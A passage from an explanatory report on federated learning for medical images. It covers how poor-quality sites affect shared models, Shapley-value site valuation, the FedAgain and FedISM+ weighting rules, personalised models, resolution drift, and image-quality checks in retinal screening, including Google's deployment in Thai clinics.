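- **Degraded images.** The network may learn less from them, or adjust its kernels to noise and blur and do slightly worse on sharp images.
- **A recognisable look.** This does harm when the mix of diagnoses differs between sites, whether the images are good or bad. A site with noisy films is easy to recognise, so it is at special risk.
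- **Wrong labels.** Radiologists who read poor films miss more, and their errors become the answers that the network learns.

If a site's images have a recognisable look, the remedy may be a more even mix of diagnoses, while wrong labels need a second reading or a better test such as CT. Lowering the site's weight, as some of the weighting methods do, reduces all three kinds of harm but also reduces whatever the site contributes.

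Removing only the worst images shows the effect of quality with less interference from the other two. *AdvBlur* (2025), which uses artificial blur to train networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, includes such a test. The researchers sorted their photographs into "Good", "Usable" and "Reject", then trained with and without the rejects. Average accuracy on three outside collections was 68.6% with them and 68.5% without. Individual results changed more, rising from 62.9% to 66.0% on one collection and falling from 68.0% to 65.7% on another. The team credits its training method for the tolerance, and it may well be right, since the method already exposes the network to blur. Results were also mixed in the prostate MRI study by Tang and colleagues, where poor scans helped on some tasks and apparently hurt on one.

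All of these experiments gathered the images in one place. Federated training might weaken the shortcut, because the network can't compare one site's images with another's during local training. But if most of a site's patients are sick, its copy of the network still learns to predict "sick" for images that look like that site's, and the server averages that copy into the shared model. How strong this effect is in practice is an open question.

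### Putting a value on a site

Pati and colleagues want better tools for measuring what each site contributes, so that a federation can decide which sites to include. The simplest method is to retrain the model without one site and compare the two versions. *Toward Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (2020) takes this leave-one-out test as its starting point.

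Many researchers prefer the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages what a site adds over every possible group of partners:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

*N* is the number of sites, *S* runs over all groups of sites that do not contain site *i*, and *v* is the accuracy of the model a group trains. Suppose sites A and B have clean data and site C has poor-quality data. The table gives invented AUCs on clean patients.

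| Partners | AUC without C | AUC with C | What C adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 1/3 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.81 | +0.01 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.80 | +0.02 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 1/3 |

Site C's Shapley value is +0.035, yet the full federation would perform better by 0.01 without it. The Shapley value is designed to divide credit fairly, and most of C's credit comes from the case where it trains alone, which will never arise. The leave-one-out test in the last row matters most for deciding whether a site should take part. All the numbers would be different if the test patients came from site C instead.

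*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) nevertheless uses the Shapley value as a proxy for the quality of a site's data. The example shows that this is risky, because the value also depends on the site's size, on how much its images overlap with its partners', and on whose patients the researchers use for testing.

An exact calculation also requires a complete federated training run for every subset of sites, as *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) points out. That is 255 runs for eight sites and more than 10²¹ for 71, so most methods approximate the scores. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that the approximate scores are uncertain, because both the approximation and the training contain random steps.

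Shapley values for individual images give some idea of which flaws do the most damage. In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) valued 2,000 chest X-rays by how much each helped a simple model detect pneumonia. They found that 41.5% of the images had a negative value, and removing the least valuable ones made the model more accurate.

Three radiologists then read the 100 images with the lowest values, the 100 with the highest and 100 chosen at random. By majority, they judged the original label wrong for 65 of the lowest-value images, 22 of the highest-value images and 20 of the random ones.

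The evidence about image quality is much weaker. The radiologists considered all 300 films good enough for diagnosis, so the study had no poor ones. In eight films part of the lung lay outside the frame, and six of these had negative values. The researchers take this as a sign that low values also indicate poor quality. But nearly half of all 300 films probably had negative values, because the selection included the 100 films with the lowest values. At that rate, six or more of the eight would have negative values by chance about one time in nine.

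### Training with and without the site

The direct way to find out whether Uganda's films helped or harmed is to train the federation repeatedly with and without them. Rubak and colleagues did this with their simulated noisy dental site, but only for patients with clean images. A full test for the tuberculosis federation would compare four versions of the shared model:

1. all eight sites;
2. the seven sites other than Uganda;
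3. all eight sites, after removing Ugandan films until tuberculosis is as common there as in the rest of the federation;
4. the seven other sites plus a clean substitute for Uganda, with the same number of films and the same share of tuberculosis.

If the second version beats the first at the other sites, the Ugandan films harm the shared model. The third and fourth versions would show why. If the clean substitute does as much harm as the real films, the cause is the uneven mix of diagnoses. If the substitute does no harm, and the real films still do after the mix is evened out, the cause is more likely to be the images or their labels. Outside radiologists could then reread the Ugandan films to determine which.

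Each version of the model needs a separate score for each site. The main result for Ugandan patients could easily be the opposite of the one for Nigerian patients, and because Nigeria supplies half the test films, an overall average would mostly reflect the Nigerian result. Sensitivity and specificity at the working cut-off matter as much as AUC, since a network that treats poor film quality as a sign of disease would mainly cause false alarms.

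Results vary randomly between training runs, so experiments need to be repeated. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, which uses patient records instead of images, is a good model for this. It plots each site's results separately, with standard errors over 250 repeated experiments. Fewer repetitions may be enough. If the AUC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, then 20 runs of each version give a standard error of 0.02 × √(2/20), or about 0.006, for the difference between two versions, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.013.

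Repeating the runs does not make up for a shortage of test patients. With a single split, the result of every run would depend on the same 50 or so Ugandan films. Dividing each site's films into ten parts and testing on a different part each time would instead use all 507 Ugandan films for testing.

Four versions with 20 runs each make 80 federated training runs, which may be hard to do over hospital networks. Fabila and colleagues report that connections often failed and that they could not always resume training afterwards. The researchers could run all 80 on one secure computer if the hospitals agreed to place copies of their films there for the length of the study, as in the fetal ultrasound experiment.

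## Whether the poor-quality site should count for less or for more

If a federation keeps a poor-quality site, FedAgain would lower the site's weight and FedISM+ would raise it, although both first measure how badly the shared model does on that site's images.

### How each rule sets the weight

FedAgain's trust formula, given earlier, combines *E*, the shared model's loss on a site's validation images, with *D*, how far the site's training moves the parameters. The server computes *D* as the straight-line distance between the parameters it sent out and the ones it got back:

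$$D_k = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(w_{k,j} - w_j\right)^2}$$

Here *j* runs over all the parameters of the network. The server then scales the trust scores so that they add up to 1. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues give an example with two sites, one with a loss of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8, the other with a loss of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6. The products of loss and distance are 0.2 and 0.3, so the site with the lower loss counts 1.5 times as much as the other, even though its update is larger.

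FedISM+ changes the training at each site as well as the weights. It steers training towards flat minima, which are settings of the parameters where the loss is low and stays low nearby. The sharpness of the loss at site *k* measures how far a setting is from that ideal:

$$S_k = \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} \ell_k(\theta + \epsilon) - \ell_k(\theta)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ_k is the loss on the site's training images, and ε is a shift of the parameters of length at most ρ. Suppose a network has a single parameter *x*, and its loss curve is either 10*x*² or *x*². Both curves reach zero at *x* = 0, but a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 on the steep curve and by 0.01 on the flat one. New patients' images move the curve slightly, which has much the same effect as shifting the parameter, so their loss should rise less at the flat minimum.

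A network with millions of parameters has too many possible shifts to test. Wu and colleagues therefore approximate the worst one by moving a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_k(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_k(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta + \epsilon^*)$$

The program climbs to the bad point, measures the slope there, goes back to where it started and takes a step of size η against that slope. The distance ρ grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In a run of 300 rounds it is 0.05 after 75 rounds and 0.1 at the end. Each site also reports its sharpness, and the server computes the weights

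$$w_k = \frac{S_k^{\,q}}{\sum_j S_j^{\,q}}$$

With the default *q* = 2, a site with twice the sharpness gets four times the weight. The server averages each new weight with the one from the previous round to keep training steady. A variant replaces the sharpness with the loss after the shift.

Suppose ten sites have the same number of images. The shared model has a loss of 0.2 at each of the nine clean sites and 0.6 at the tenth, which has poor-quality images. Training moves the parameters twice as far at the tenth site as at a clean one. FedAvg gives the tenth site 10% of the weight, and FedAgain gives it 1.8%. If FedISM+ weights by loss, it gives the tenth site 50% at the start of training.

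Over time, the extra weight under FedISM+ should lower the tenth site's loss, and the site's weight then falls back towards 10%. But under FedAgain, a site with 1.8% of the weight barely changes the shared model, so its loss stays high and its weight stays low.

Information loss is a problem for the first of these. If part of the training loss at the tenth site comes from detail that its scanner never recorded, giving the site more weight will not remove that part. FedISM+ would keep giving the site a large share of the influence with little benefit, and the model would perform worse at the other nine sites.

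### Twenty simulated sites, four of them with damaged images

Wu and colleagues tested their method on two public collections. The network sorted 25,000 CT slices of the head into five types of bleeding inside the skull, and 25,331 skin photographs into eight diseases. They kept a fifth of each collection for testing and divided the rest among 20 simulated sites with different mixes of diagnoses. In separate runs, they added random noise or motion blur to the images of four sites.

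They made a degraded copy of every test image, using the same kind of damage, so the clean and degraded scores come from the same cases. The score is balanced accuracy, the mean accuracy across classes. Random guessing would give 20% on the CT slices and 12.5% on the skin photographs.

| Images and damage | FedAvg, clean | FedAvg, degraded | FedISM+, clean | FedISM+, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
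| Head CT, noise | 76.8% | 53.7% | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| Head CT, motion blur | 76.0% | 68.7% | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Skin, noise | 64.4% | 38.3% | 69.1% | 50.8% |
| Skin, motion blur | 67.2% | 55.0% | 72.3% | 65.5% |

FedISM+ (here the version that weights by sharpness) improved every score, with large gains on degraded images. With noise on CT, the gap between clean and degraded images shrank from 23.1 points to 12.6. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap is due to information loss. Training a network on all 20,000 training slices, pooled and with the noise added to every one, and testing it on noisy test images would give a good estimate. If that network also scored about 65%, no weighting rule could do much better.

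The older method FedISM, which keeps ρ fixed, scored 64.5% on the noisy CT slices, so the growing ρ added almost nothing there. The growing ρ helped more with blurred skin photographs, where FedISM scored 62.5%.

Earlier fairness methods did less well. One of them, Agnostic-FL, pursues the max-min goal most literally, by concentrating training on whichever site is performing worst. With noise on CT it scored 55.1% on clean slices and 46.7% on noisy ones, worse than FedAvg on both. Wu and colleagues describe it as unstable, and its results varied by about seven points.

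### What the extra weight costs

FedISM+ is FedAvg with two changes, and Wu and colleagues also tested each change alone on the noisy CT task. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that every site has the same number of patients and therefore that a fifth of all patients have degraded images.

| Training | Clean images | Degraded images | Average over all patients |
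|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 76.8% | 53.7% | 72.1% |
| Flat-minimum training only | 78.8% | 53.5% | 73.8% |
| Sharpness weights only | 74.5% | 59.2% | 71.4% |
| Both (FedISM+) | 77.2% | 64.6% | 74.7% |

Sharpness weights alone raised accuracy by 5.5 points on degraded images and lowered it by 2.3 on clean ones. Wu and colleagues report this as a rise in average accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%, but their average counts clean and degraded images equally. If four patients in five have clean images, average accuracy falls by 0.7 points. The weights alone would raise average accuracy only if more than about 29% of patients had degraded images.

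FedISM+ beats FedAvg on clean images too, but clean sites would score 78.8% instead of 77.2% if a federation adopted flat-minimum training and left the weights unchanged. Compared with that option, changing the weights lowers the clean sites' score by 1.65 points and raises the poor-quality sites' score by 11.0.

In a group of 1,000 patients, 200 of them at poor-quality sites, that is roughly 22 more correct answers among the 200 and 13 fewer among the 800. Average accuracy improves as long as more than about 13% of patients have degraded images. So the two components work much better together than apart, with a small loss of accuracy at clean sites.

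In the 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues, the gain from weighting depends heavily on how many sites have degraded images. These are the results of FedISM on noisy CT, next to flat-minimum training without the weights:

| Sites with noise | Flat-minimum training, clean | Flat-minimum training, degraded | FedISM, clean | FedISM, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 80.0% | 46.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
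| 4 of 20 | 79.2% | 55.3% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| 6 of 20 | 78.6% | 62.2% | 78.7% | 66.9% |

With six noisy sites, the weights improved performance on degraded images by 4.7 points without reducing it at clean sites. With two noisy sites, they improved performance on degraded images by almost 12 points and reduced it at clean sites by about one. Ordinary training therefore takes the least account of a poor-quality site when it is the only one, and that site would probably gain the most from extra weight.

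Wu and colleagues also report the standard deviation of AUC across sites, which on noisy CT fell from 4.08 points with FedAvg to 2.03 with FedISM+. This adds nothing to the results above, because every clean site received the same clean test set and every poor-quality site the same degraded one. With four degraded sites in 20, the standard deviation is always 0.4 times the gap between the clean and degraded AUCs. A method can also shrink it by doing worse on clean images, as Wu and colleagues point out about the competing method FedGA, so equal accuracy is a poor goal in itself.

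### FedAgain on kidney stones

Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues tested FedAgain on three collections of kidney stone photographs. Most of the work used two of them, with 366 photographs from a handheld camera and 409 from a flexible endoscope inside a model of the urinary tract. The third was a public set of 1,426 photographs from a camera fixed to a stand. The researchers cut the photographs into small patches and trained a network to recognise six types of stone in each collection, usually with ten simulated sites and ten rounds of training.

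The FedAgain experiments damaged some sites' training images with noise, blur, poor contrast and similar defects, but tested the shared model only on clean images. They therefore measure how well FedAgain protects patients at the other sites, but not how well the model works for patients at the corrupted sites.

As protection, it worked fairly well. This is the mean accuracy over seven sets of patches drawn from the three collections, where severity runs from 1 to 5:

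| Corrupted sites | FedAvg | Median | Bulyan | FedAgain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, severity 3 | 75.3% | 74.0% | 76.0% | about 75% |
| 30%, severity 4 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| 40%, severity 5 | 68.1% | 75.1% | 64.6% | 72.9% |

With few corrupted sites, the choice of rule hardly mattered. With 40%, FedAgain beat FedAvg by almost five points, but a much simpler rule did better still. That rule, the median, sets each parameter to the middle one of the values that the sites return. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues prefer FedAgain because, they write, the median requires the server to know how many sites are corrupted. By their own definition it does not, since the server only has to sort the values and pick the middle one. (Bulyan, which first selects a group of trusted updates, is more complicated.)

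In this experiment, the paper also describes the corrupted sites as sending corrupted updates, to imitate an attack or a system failure. If so, the table is better evidence about those problems than about a hospital with a bad camera.

Other experiments varied the number of sites and kept 30% of them corrupted. At 20 sites, FedAgain beat FedAvg by 5.4 points on the handheld camera's photographs and by 8.3 on the endoscope's, but it was 2.3 points worse on the public set. When each simulated hospital specialised in a few types of stone, the two methods scored almost the same over all seven sets, at 75.0% and 75.3%.

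The first version of the method, from the 2025 paper by Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues, was instead meant to detect damaged images. The researchers simulated 20 sites, six of them with damaged images, and tested how well the resulting autoencoder told damaged photographs from clean ones at severity 4. It detected random noise with accuracies from 0.96 to 1.00. For motion blur, zoom blur and lost resolution, its accuracy was 0.500 on every set of photographs, the same as guessing.

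The motivating example for FedAgain was an endoscope that always produces blurry images. The method's autoencoder probably misses blur because a blurred photograph has little fine detail and is easy to reconstruct from a short code. The reconstruction error may then be no higher than for a sharp photograph, and since FedAgain uses that error to set each site's weight, a blurry site could keep its full weight.

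The gains over FedAvg in detecting damage were also uneven. On one set of photographs, precision rose by 14.5% and F1 by 10.2%. On two of the three endoscope sets, both fell slightly. AUC rose on all six sets, by 0.1% to 2.7%.

### A broken camera or an old one

The right weight depends on what the site's next images will look like. Suppose a hospital has repaired a camera that was out of focus for three months. Its future patients won't have images like the blurred ones, so the hospital loses nothing if those images count for little. It could also remove them before training, which is simpler than any weighting rule and keeps its good images at full weight. FedAgain's tests on clean images fit this case.

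A clinic that can't afford a new machine will produce images next year that are as noisy as this year's. Giving the clinic less weight in training makes the shared model worse for its patients, and a test on clean images will not detect this. Extra weight makes sense for such a clinic, although it can't recover information the images have lost.

Hard cases and wrong labels can raise a site's loss, just as poor images can. A referral hospital with excellent scanners may have a high loss because it sees the hardest cases. FedAgain would then give it less weight, while FedISM+ could give it much of the influence, leaving less for the clinic with the old machine.

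Li and colleagues recognise that validation losses at different hospitals may not be comparable, so they convert each site's loss into a score relative to the other sites. But a relative score still doesn't show whether a site's loss is high because of a bad camera or a difficult group of patients.

Hospital staff can usually explain why their site's images are poor. Researchers developed federated learning for millions of phones, where they could not ask every owner about the camera. A federation of 20 hospitals can ask each radiology department what equipment it uses, whether it has had a fault and when it expects a replacement. The hospitals can then agree on the weights and use the measured loss only to detect unreported faults. None of the weighting studies tested this approach, although it would remove much of the guesswork from deciding whether to give a poor-quality site less weight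 or more.

Flat-minimum training without extra weights gave the best accuracy at clean sites, and FedISM+ gave the best accuracy at poor-quality sites. The choice between them can't be settled by measurement alone, because it depends on the federation's goal. To get the highest average accuracy, a federation would choose according to how many patients each group of sites has. If it wants to help the worst-off site, it would accept some loss of accuracy at other sites, and it should decide beforehand how much.

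### Models partly fitted to each site

Much of this conflict arises because every site must use the same model. In the previous section's toy model, the best weight for the clean sites was very different from the best weight for the poor-quality site, so no single average could suit both. *Personalised* federated learning lets sites use different models. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) gives the usual argument for this, which is that when sites differ strongly, it is very hard to train one model that works well everywhere. The study tests its own approach on skin photographs from separate real sites.

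*Ditto* (2020) keeps ordinary federated training and gives each site a second, personal model. The site trains it on its own images but pays a penalty for straying from the shared model:

$$\min_{v_k}\; \ell_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w\rVert^2$$

*w* is the shared model, *v_k* is the personal one, and λ sets how strongly the personal model is pulled toward the shared one. In the three-site example from the first section, site C's own training moved a parameter to 0.90, and the shared value was 0.50. If the site's own data and the shared model pull equally hard, the parameter settles at 0.70 in the personal model. With a very large λ the site uses the shared model, and with λ near zero it has a local model that learns nothing from the other sites.

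The server can now limit the influence of site C's updates without leaving the clinic's patients with a poorly fitting model. In tests on general federated benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between devices was about 10% lower than with the best fairness methods, and accuracy was similar or better.

**Local normalization layers.** *FedBN* (2021) makes a smaller change, in which each site keeps its own batch normalization layers and the server averages everything else. In the earlier example, an edge-detecting feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp films, and blur halved both. A real edge gave 18 on a sharp film and 9 on a blurred one. If the server averages the stored means and variances of two such sites, it gets a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. After normalization, the sharp edge becomes 3.3 and the blurred edge 0.5. Ordinary texture on a sharp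 film, at the old mean of 10, becomes 0.8, so the later layers receive a stronger signal from harmless texture at the sharp site than from a real edge at the blurred one. If each site uses its own averages, the edge becomes 2 and the texture 0 at both sites.

*FedBN* reports clear improvements when images look different from site to site, and proves for a simplified network that training converges faster. The method can't undo noise, for the reason given earlier. A hospital that joins after training has no normalization layers of its own, so it must first estimate its averages from its own images.

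An early study of medical images came to the opposite conclusion about these layers. Qu, Balachandar and Rubin (2021), in *An Experimental Study of Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning Methods*, simulated four hospitals with brain PET scans and with retinal photographs. When the mix of diagnoses differed greatly between hospitals, the accuracy of FedAvg on the PET scans fell by 23%. At first, each hospital kept its own stored means and variances, and some hospitals' models did worse on their own test images than models from other hospitals did. Averaging the means and variances across hospitals as well raised accuracy by 16%.

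Both results can be right. When hospitals use different scanners, a local average reflects the scanner, so keeping it corrects for the difference. When one hospital has mostly sick patients, its average partly reflects the disease, so normalising by it removes some of the signal. A poor-quality site may well differ in both ways, as Uganda's films did in the tuberculosis federation. It should compare the two settings on held-out patients before choosing one.

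Qu and colleagues were also among the first to test differences in how hospitals acquire their images. In one version, they lowered the resolution by a factor of 4 at one hospital, 3 at the next and 2 at the third, and left the fourth unchanged. In another they added noise and motion blur, and in a third version they grouped the PET scans by scanner manufacturer. They called such differences a "critical hurdle" for federated learning in practice and left remedies, such as removing noise or matching image brightness, for later work.

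**Fine-tuning after federation.** In the simplest form of personalisation, each site takes the finished shared model and trains it a little longer on its own images. This can take very little data when the starting model is good. In the fetal ultrasound study, four to six patients per centre were enough. But a network that trains on copies of only 16 patients, as in the prostate study, may memorise them. A clinic should therefore leave some patients out of fine-tuning and keep the shared model if the fine-tuned one doesn't do better on them.

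With personalised models, a federation of 20 hospitals ends up with 20 models, and someone has to check each of them, often with very few test patients at the site that needs it most. Wu and colleagues compared FedISM+ only with FedAvg and other fairness methods, and Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues compared FedAgain only with FedAvg and other methods that produce one shared model. Neither group tested whether local normalization layers or a few rounds of fine-tuning would help the poor-quality site as much as changing its weight. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues list combining trust weights with personalised models as future work.

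### Resolution drift

Differences in resolution alone can also make a shared model less accurate, which Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) call resolution drift in *Mitigating Resolution-Drift in Federated Learning*. Three sites together trained a transformer to locate joints such as elbows and knees in photographs of people, a non-medical task that resembles the measurement of heart size that Li and colleagues studied in dogs. The researchers tested the model on coarse images of 128 × 96 pixels. Accuracy was 52.8 when all three sites had coarse images. It fell to 51.6 when one site had coarse images, one medium and one fine, and to 51.3 when two had fine ones. The drop is small, but better images at the partner sites should have raised accuracy.

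Their remedy, multi-resolution distillation, leaves the server's weights alone and changes the training at each site. The site shrinks each of its images to one or two coarser sizes and runs the network on every version. The loss is then

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{i \ge 1} \lVert y^{(i-1)} - U\,y^{(i)} \rVert^2$$

where $y^{(0)}$ is the network's output for the original image, $y^{(i)}$ its output for the *i*-th coarser copy, and *U* enlarges the coarser output so that the two can be compared. The finer output serves as a fixed target, and training pulls the coarser one towards it. The table shows what this did for the site with the coarse images when its two partners had medium and fine ones.

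| Model and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The site's own model, coarse images | 46.7 |
| Shared model, coarse images | 51.8 |
| Shared model with distillation, coarse images | 57.2 |
| The same, after enlarging the images to 256 × 192 pixels | 69.7 |

The biggest gain comes from the last step, enlarging the images, which adds no detail. The same model scored 69.5 on real 256 × 192 pixel images, so the coarse images had lost almost nothing that the task needed. Accuracy had suffered because the joints were an unfamiliar size in pixels. Lim and colleagues do not report how the ordinary shared model does on enlarged images, but it scored 68.5 on real images of that size, so enlarging might well have been enough without distillation.

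Hospital software normally scales every image to one input size before it reaches the network, so drift caused by differing image sizes is less of a concern in diagnosis than it looks. Lim and colleagues also expect this drift to be weaker in networks that only classify. When they compared two ready-made networks, the classifier's internal features barely depended on input size, while the features of a network that outlines objects did depend on it.

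The distillation experiments are also relevant to how sites should be weighted. In one, a single site with fine images joined up to 11 sites with coarse ones, and each site had 1,000 images. Accuracy on fine images rose with each coarse partner up to the fifth and then dipped slightly, but it always stayed above what the site achieved alone. In another, four sites with only fine images also trained on shrunken copies of them, which raised accuracy on the coarsest test images by 27.6%. Clean sites can apparently prepare a model for a poor-quality site without using its images or changing any site's weight, when the defect is as easy to imitate as coarse sampling.

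### What simulated sites leave out

Nearly all of the evidence on weighting comes from good images that researchers damaged with software. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) took networks trained on ordinary street scenes and tested them on simulated damage and on photographs taken in real adverse conditions. Networks that did well on one generally did well on the other, which supports using simulated damage to rank methods. But the correlation does not show that the losses are equally large, and a weighting rule has to balance the size of one site's loss against another's. Because the study used street scenes, it also doesn't cover how image quality affects radiologists' labels.

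The simulated federations differ from real ones in ways that probably favour the weighting rules:

- In the tests of FedISM+, all four poor-quality sites had the same defect, so they taught the model the same lesson. Four real clinics might have four different defects.
- Every site had about 1,000 training images on average, and the damaged sites were no smaller than the others. FedISM+ ignores the number of images, so a real clinic with 50 films could receive a large share of the weight, and the model could start to memorise those films.
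- The labels came from the undamaged images. At a real clinic, doctors label what they can see, and a site with many missed findings would look to the server like a site that needs more help.
- FedAgain's list of defects came from a general benchmark and includes snow, frost and fog. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for clinical artefacts.

The kidney stone collections could support a more realistic test, because their quality already differs. The camera on the stand took the cleanest photographs, the handheld camera's were slightly worse, and the endoscope's had the most blur and the most uneven light. Researchers could treat each collection as one site, train on the three stone types that occur in all of them, and score every weighting rule on each site's own test photographs. The experiments so far have instead divided each collection among simulated sites.

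Such a test would also show who is harmed when a site gets a low weight. Doctors want the program to recognise a stone during the operation, while it is still in the patient. The images they will see through the endoscope are most like those from the site with the worst photographs.

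## Better images, restoration and quality checks

Changing a site's weight in federated training doesn't improve its images. Tang and colleagues prioritize image quality and would either improve the images or select training images more strictly. Only a better original image can fix information loss. Restoration software and training on poor images mainly reduce mismatch loss. A quality check doesn't restore accuracy, but it can prevent the network from making a diagnosis when an image shows too little.

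### Taking a better picture

In eye screening, staff can repeat a photograph on the spot. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, tested a program that checked the quality of each retinal photograph as soon as staff had taken it. The program classified 1,487 (28.7%) of 5,176 photographs of 1,294 people over 65 as poor. Staff retook each of these only once, because the flash makes the pupil contract. The program accepted 1,065 of the new photographs, which left 8.2% of the total poor.

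On the retaken photographs, the AUC for telling healthy eyes from diseased ones rose from 0.780 to 0.912, and for mild disease from 0.880 to 0.933. But sensitivity fell from 91.6% to 79.1% for moderate disease and from 86.0% to 75.3% for severe disease, while specificity rose for both. The network had probably been giving blurred photographs higher scores for these grades, which helped detect some sick patients but also caused false alarms. A lower cut-off might recover the lost sensitivity, so a site that improves its images should recheck its cut-offs.

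Eye drops that widen the pupil also make more photographs readable. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) summarises a study of 1,052 primary-care patients, 45% of whom needed drops for a readable photograph. With drops, 91.7% of all patients had a readable photograph, so the drops worked for about four in five of those who needed them. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested a handheld camera on 700 people and found that the share with at least one unreadable eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4% after drops.

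Staff training took only an hour to two weeks in the 18 studies reviewed by Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025) in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In one American study, most of the camera operators in primary care had never photographed a retina. They got readable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt and 97% when they could use pupil-dilating drops, compared with 98% in eye clinics.

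Results were much worse in a 2024 study at Temple University in Philadelphia, reported by The Hospitalist. In that study, 42.5% of photographs from nine primary-care sites were unusable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics. Every operator had trained on the camera, yet some photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. Madelyn Class, who led the study, suspected that some operators were rushed or out of practice. By contrast, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that 99.8% of 1,996 photographs were readable in a programme that used one camera model under constant lighting. The programmes had different patients and standards for a readable image, so these figures do not show how much training or lighting contributed.

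The time and money required are harder to estimate. In the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, taking the photographs or completing the screening took about 7 to 15 minutes per patient. Doctors in two interview studies worried about start-up costs, although those in the German study also mentioned cheap equipment and the chance to borrow it.

Retakes and staff training should help with X-rays too, since positioning accounted for 77% of rejected images in the large audit described at the start. However, every retake adds radiation. Retakes and training do little for an ageing detector, because its second image will be as noisy as its first. A site with an ageing detector needs a repair, a new detector or, where safe, a higher dose.

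### How a quality check decides

Dai and colleagues' program learned from 466,247 photographs that ophthalmologists had scored by a fixed rule:

$$\text{score} = \text{clarity} + \text{field} - \text{artefacts}$$

The quality score adds clarity and field, each rated from 1 to 10, and subtracts artefacts, such as glare or shadows, rated from 0 to 10. A photograph that scores below 12 counts as unreadable. A photograph sharp enough to show every lesion gets 10 for clarity, but if it misses both the macula, the centre of sharp vision, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, it gets 1 for field. Its score is then at most 11, so it fails despite its sharpness. A well-centred photograph that shows most lesions but has artefacts over a third of its area scores 8 + 10 − 6 = 12 and passes.

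The share of images a system leaves undecided depends on its developers' choices as well as on the images. *Sensitivity and specificity of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs* (Bawankar, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bosch system whose developers set its thresholds so that 10% to 20% of test images would be inconclusive. In six Indian centres, the inconclusive rate was 3.9%.

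Human readers also disagree about when a photograph is too poor to read. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that the share of photographs called unreadable in an American city programme ranged from 3% to 27% across readers.

Some quality checks reject very few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a trial in India in which human graders could not read 50 of 686 eyes, but the software rejected only four. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had a cataract, which needs attention even if the retina is healthy. Such a system may give an all-clear to a patient whose retina nobody could see.

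General AI models that read images are not yet a dependable substitute. *MedQ-Engine* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several with multiple-choice questions about defects in medical images. The best general model tested, GPT-4o, answered 64.8% correctly, compared with 82.5% for human experts. A much smaller model reached 78.2% after training on 10,000 examples chosen to target its weaknesses. Newer general models may do better than GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared.

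### Google's system in Thai clinics

The best-known account of a strict image-quality check comes from Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's system could return a result in less than ten minutes, and its laboratory accuracy was above 90%.

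More than a fifth of the images failed the system's quality check, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, while the system had been trained on high-quality images. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and some lost time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the system processed images remotely. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

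Beede said the system also made people who were good at their jobs even better, and called one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable" with it. Google's team began planning changes with local staff, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

A larger Thai trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images. The system referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients, for disease, poor vision or unreadable images. Tran and colleagues note that it still called more images unreadable than the specialists did.

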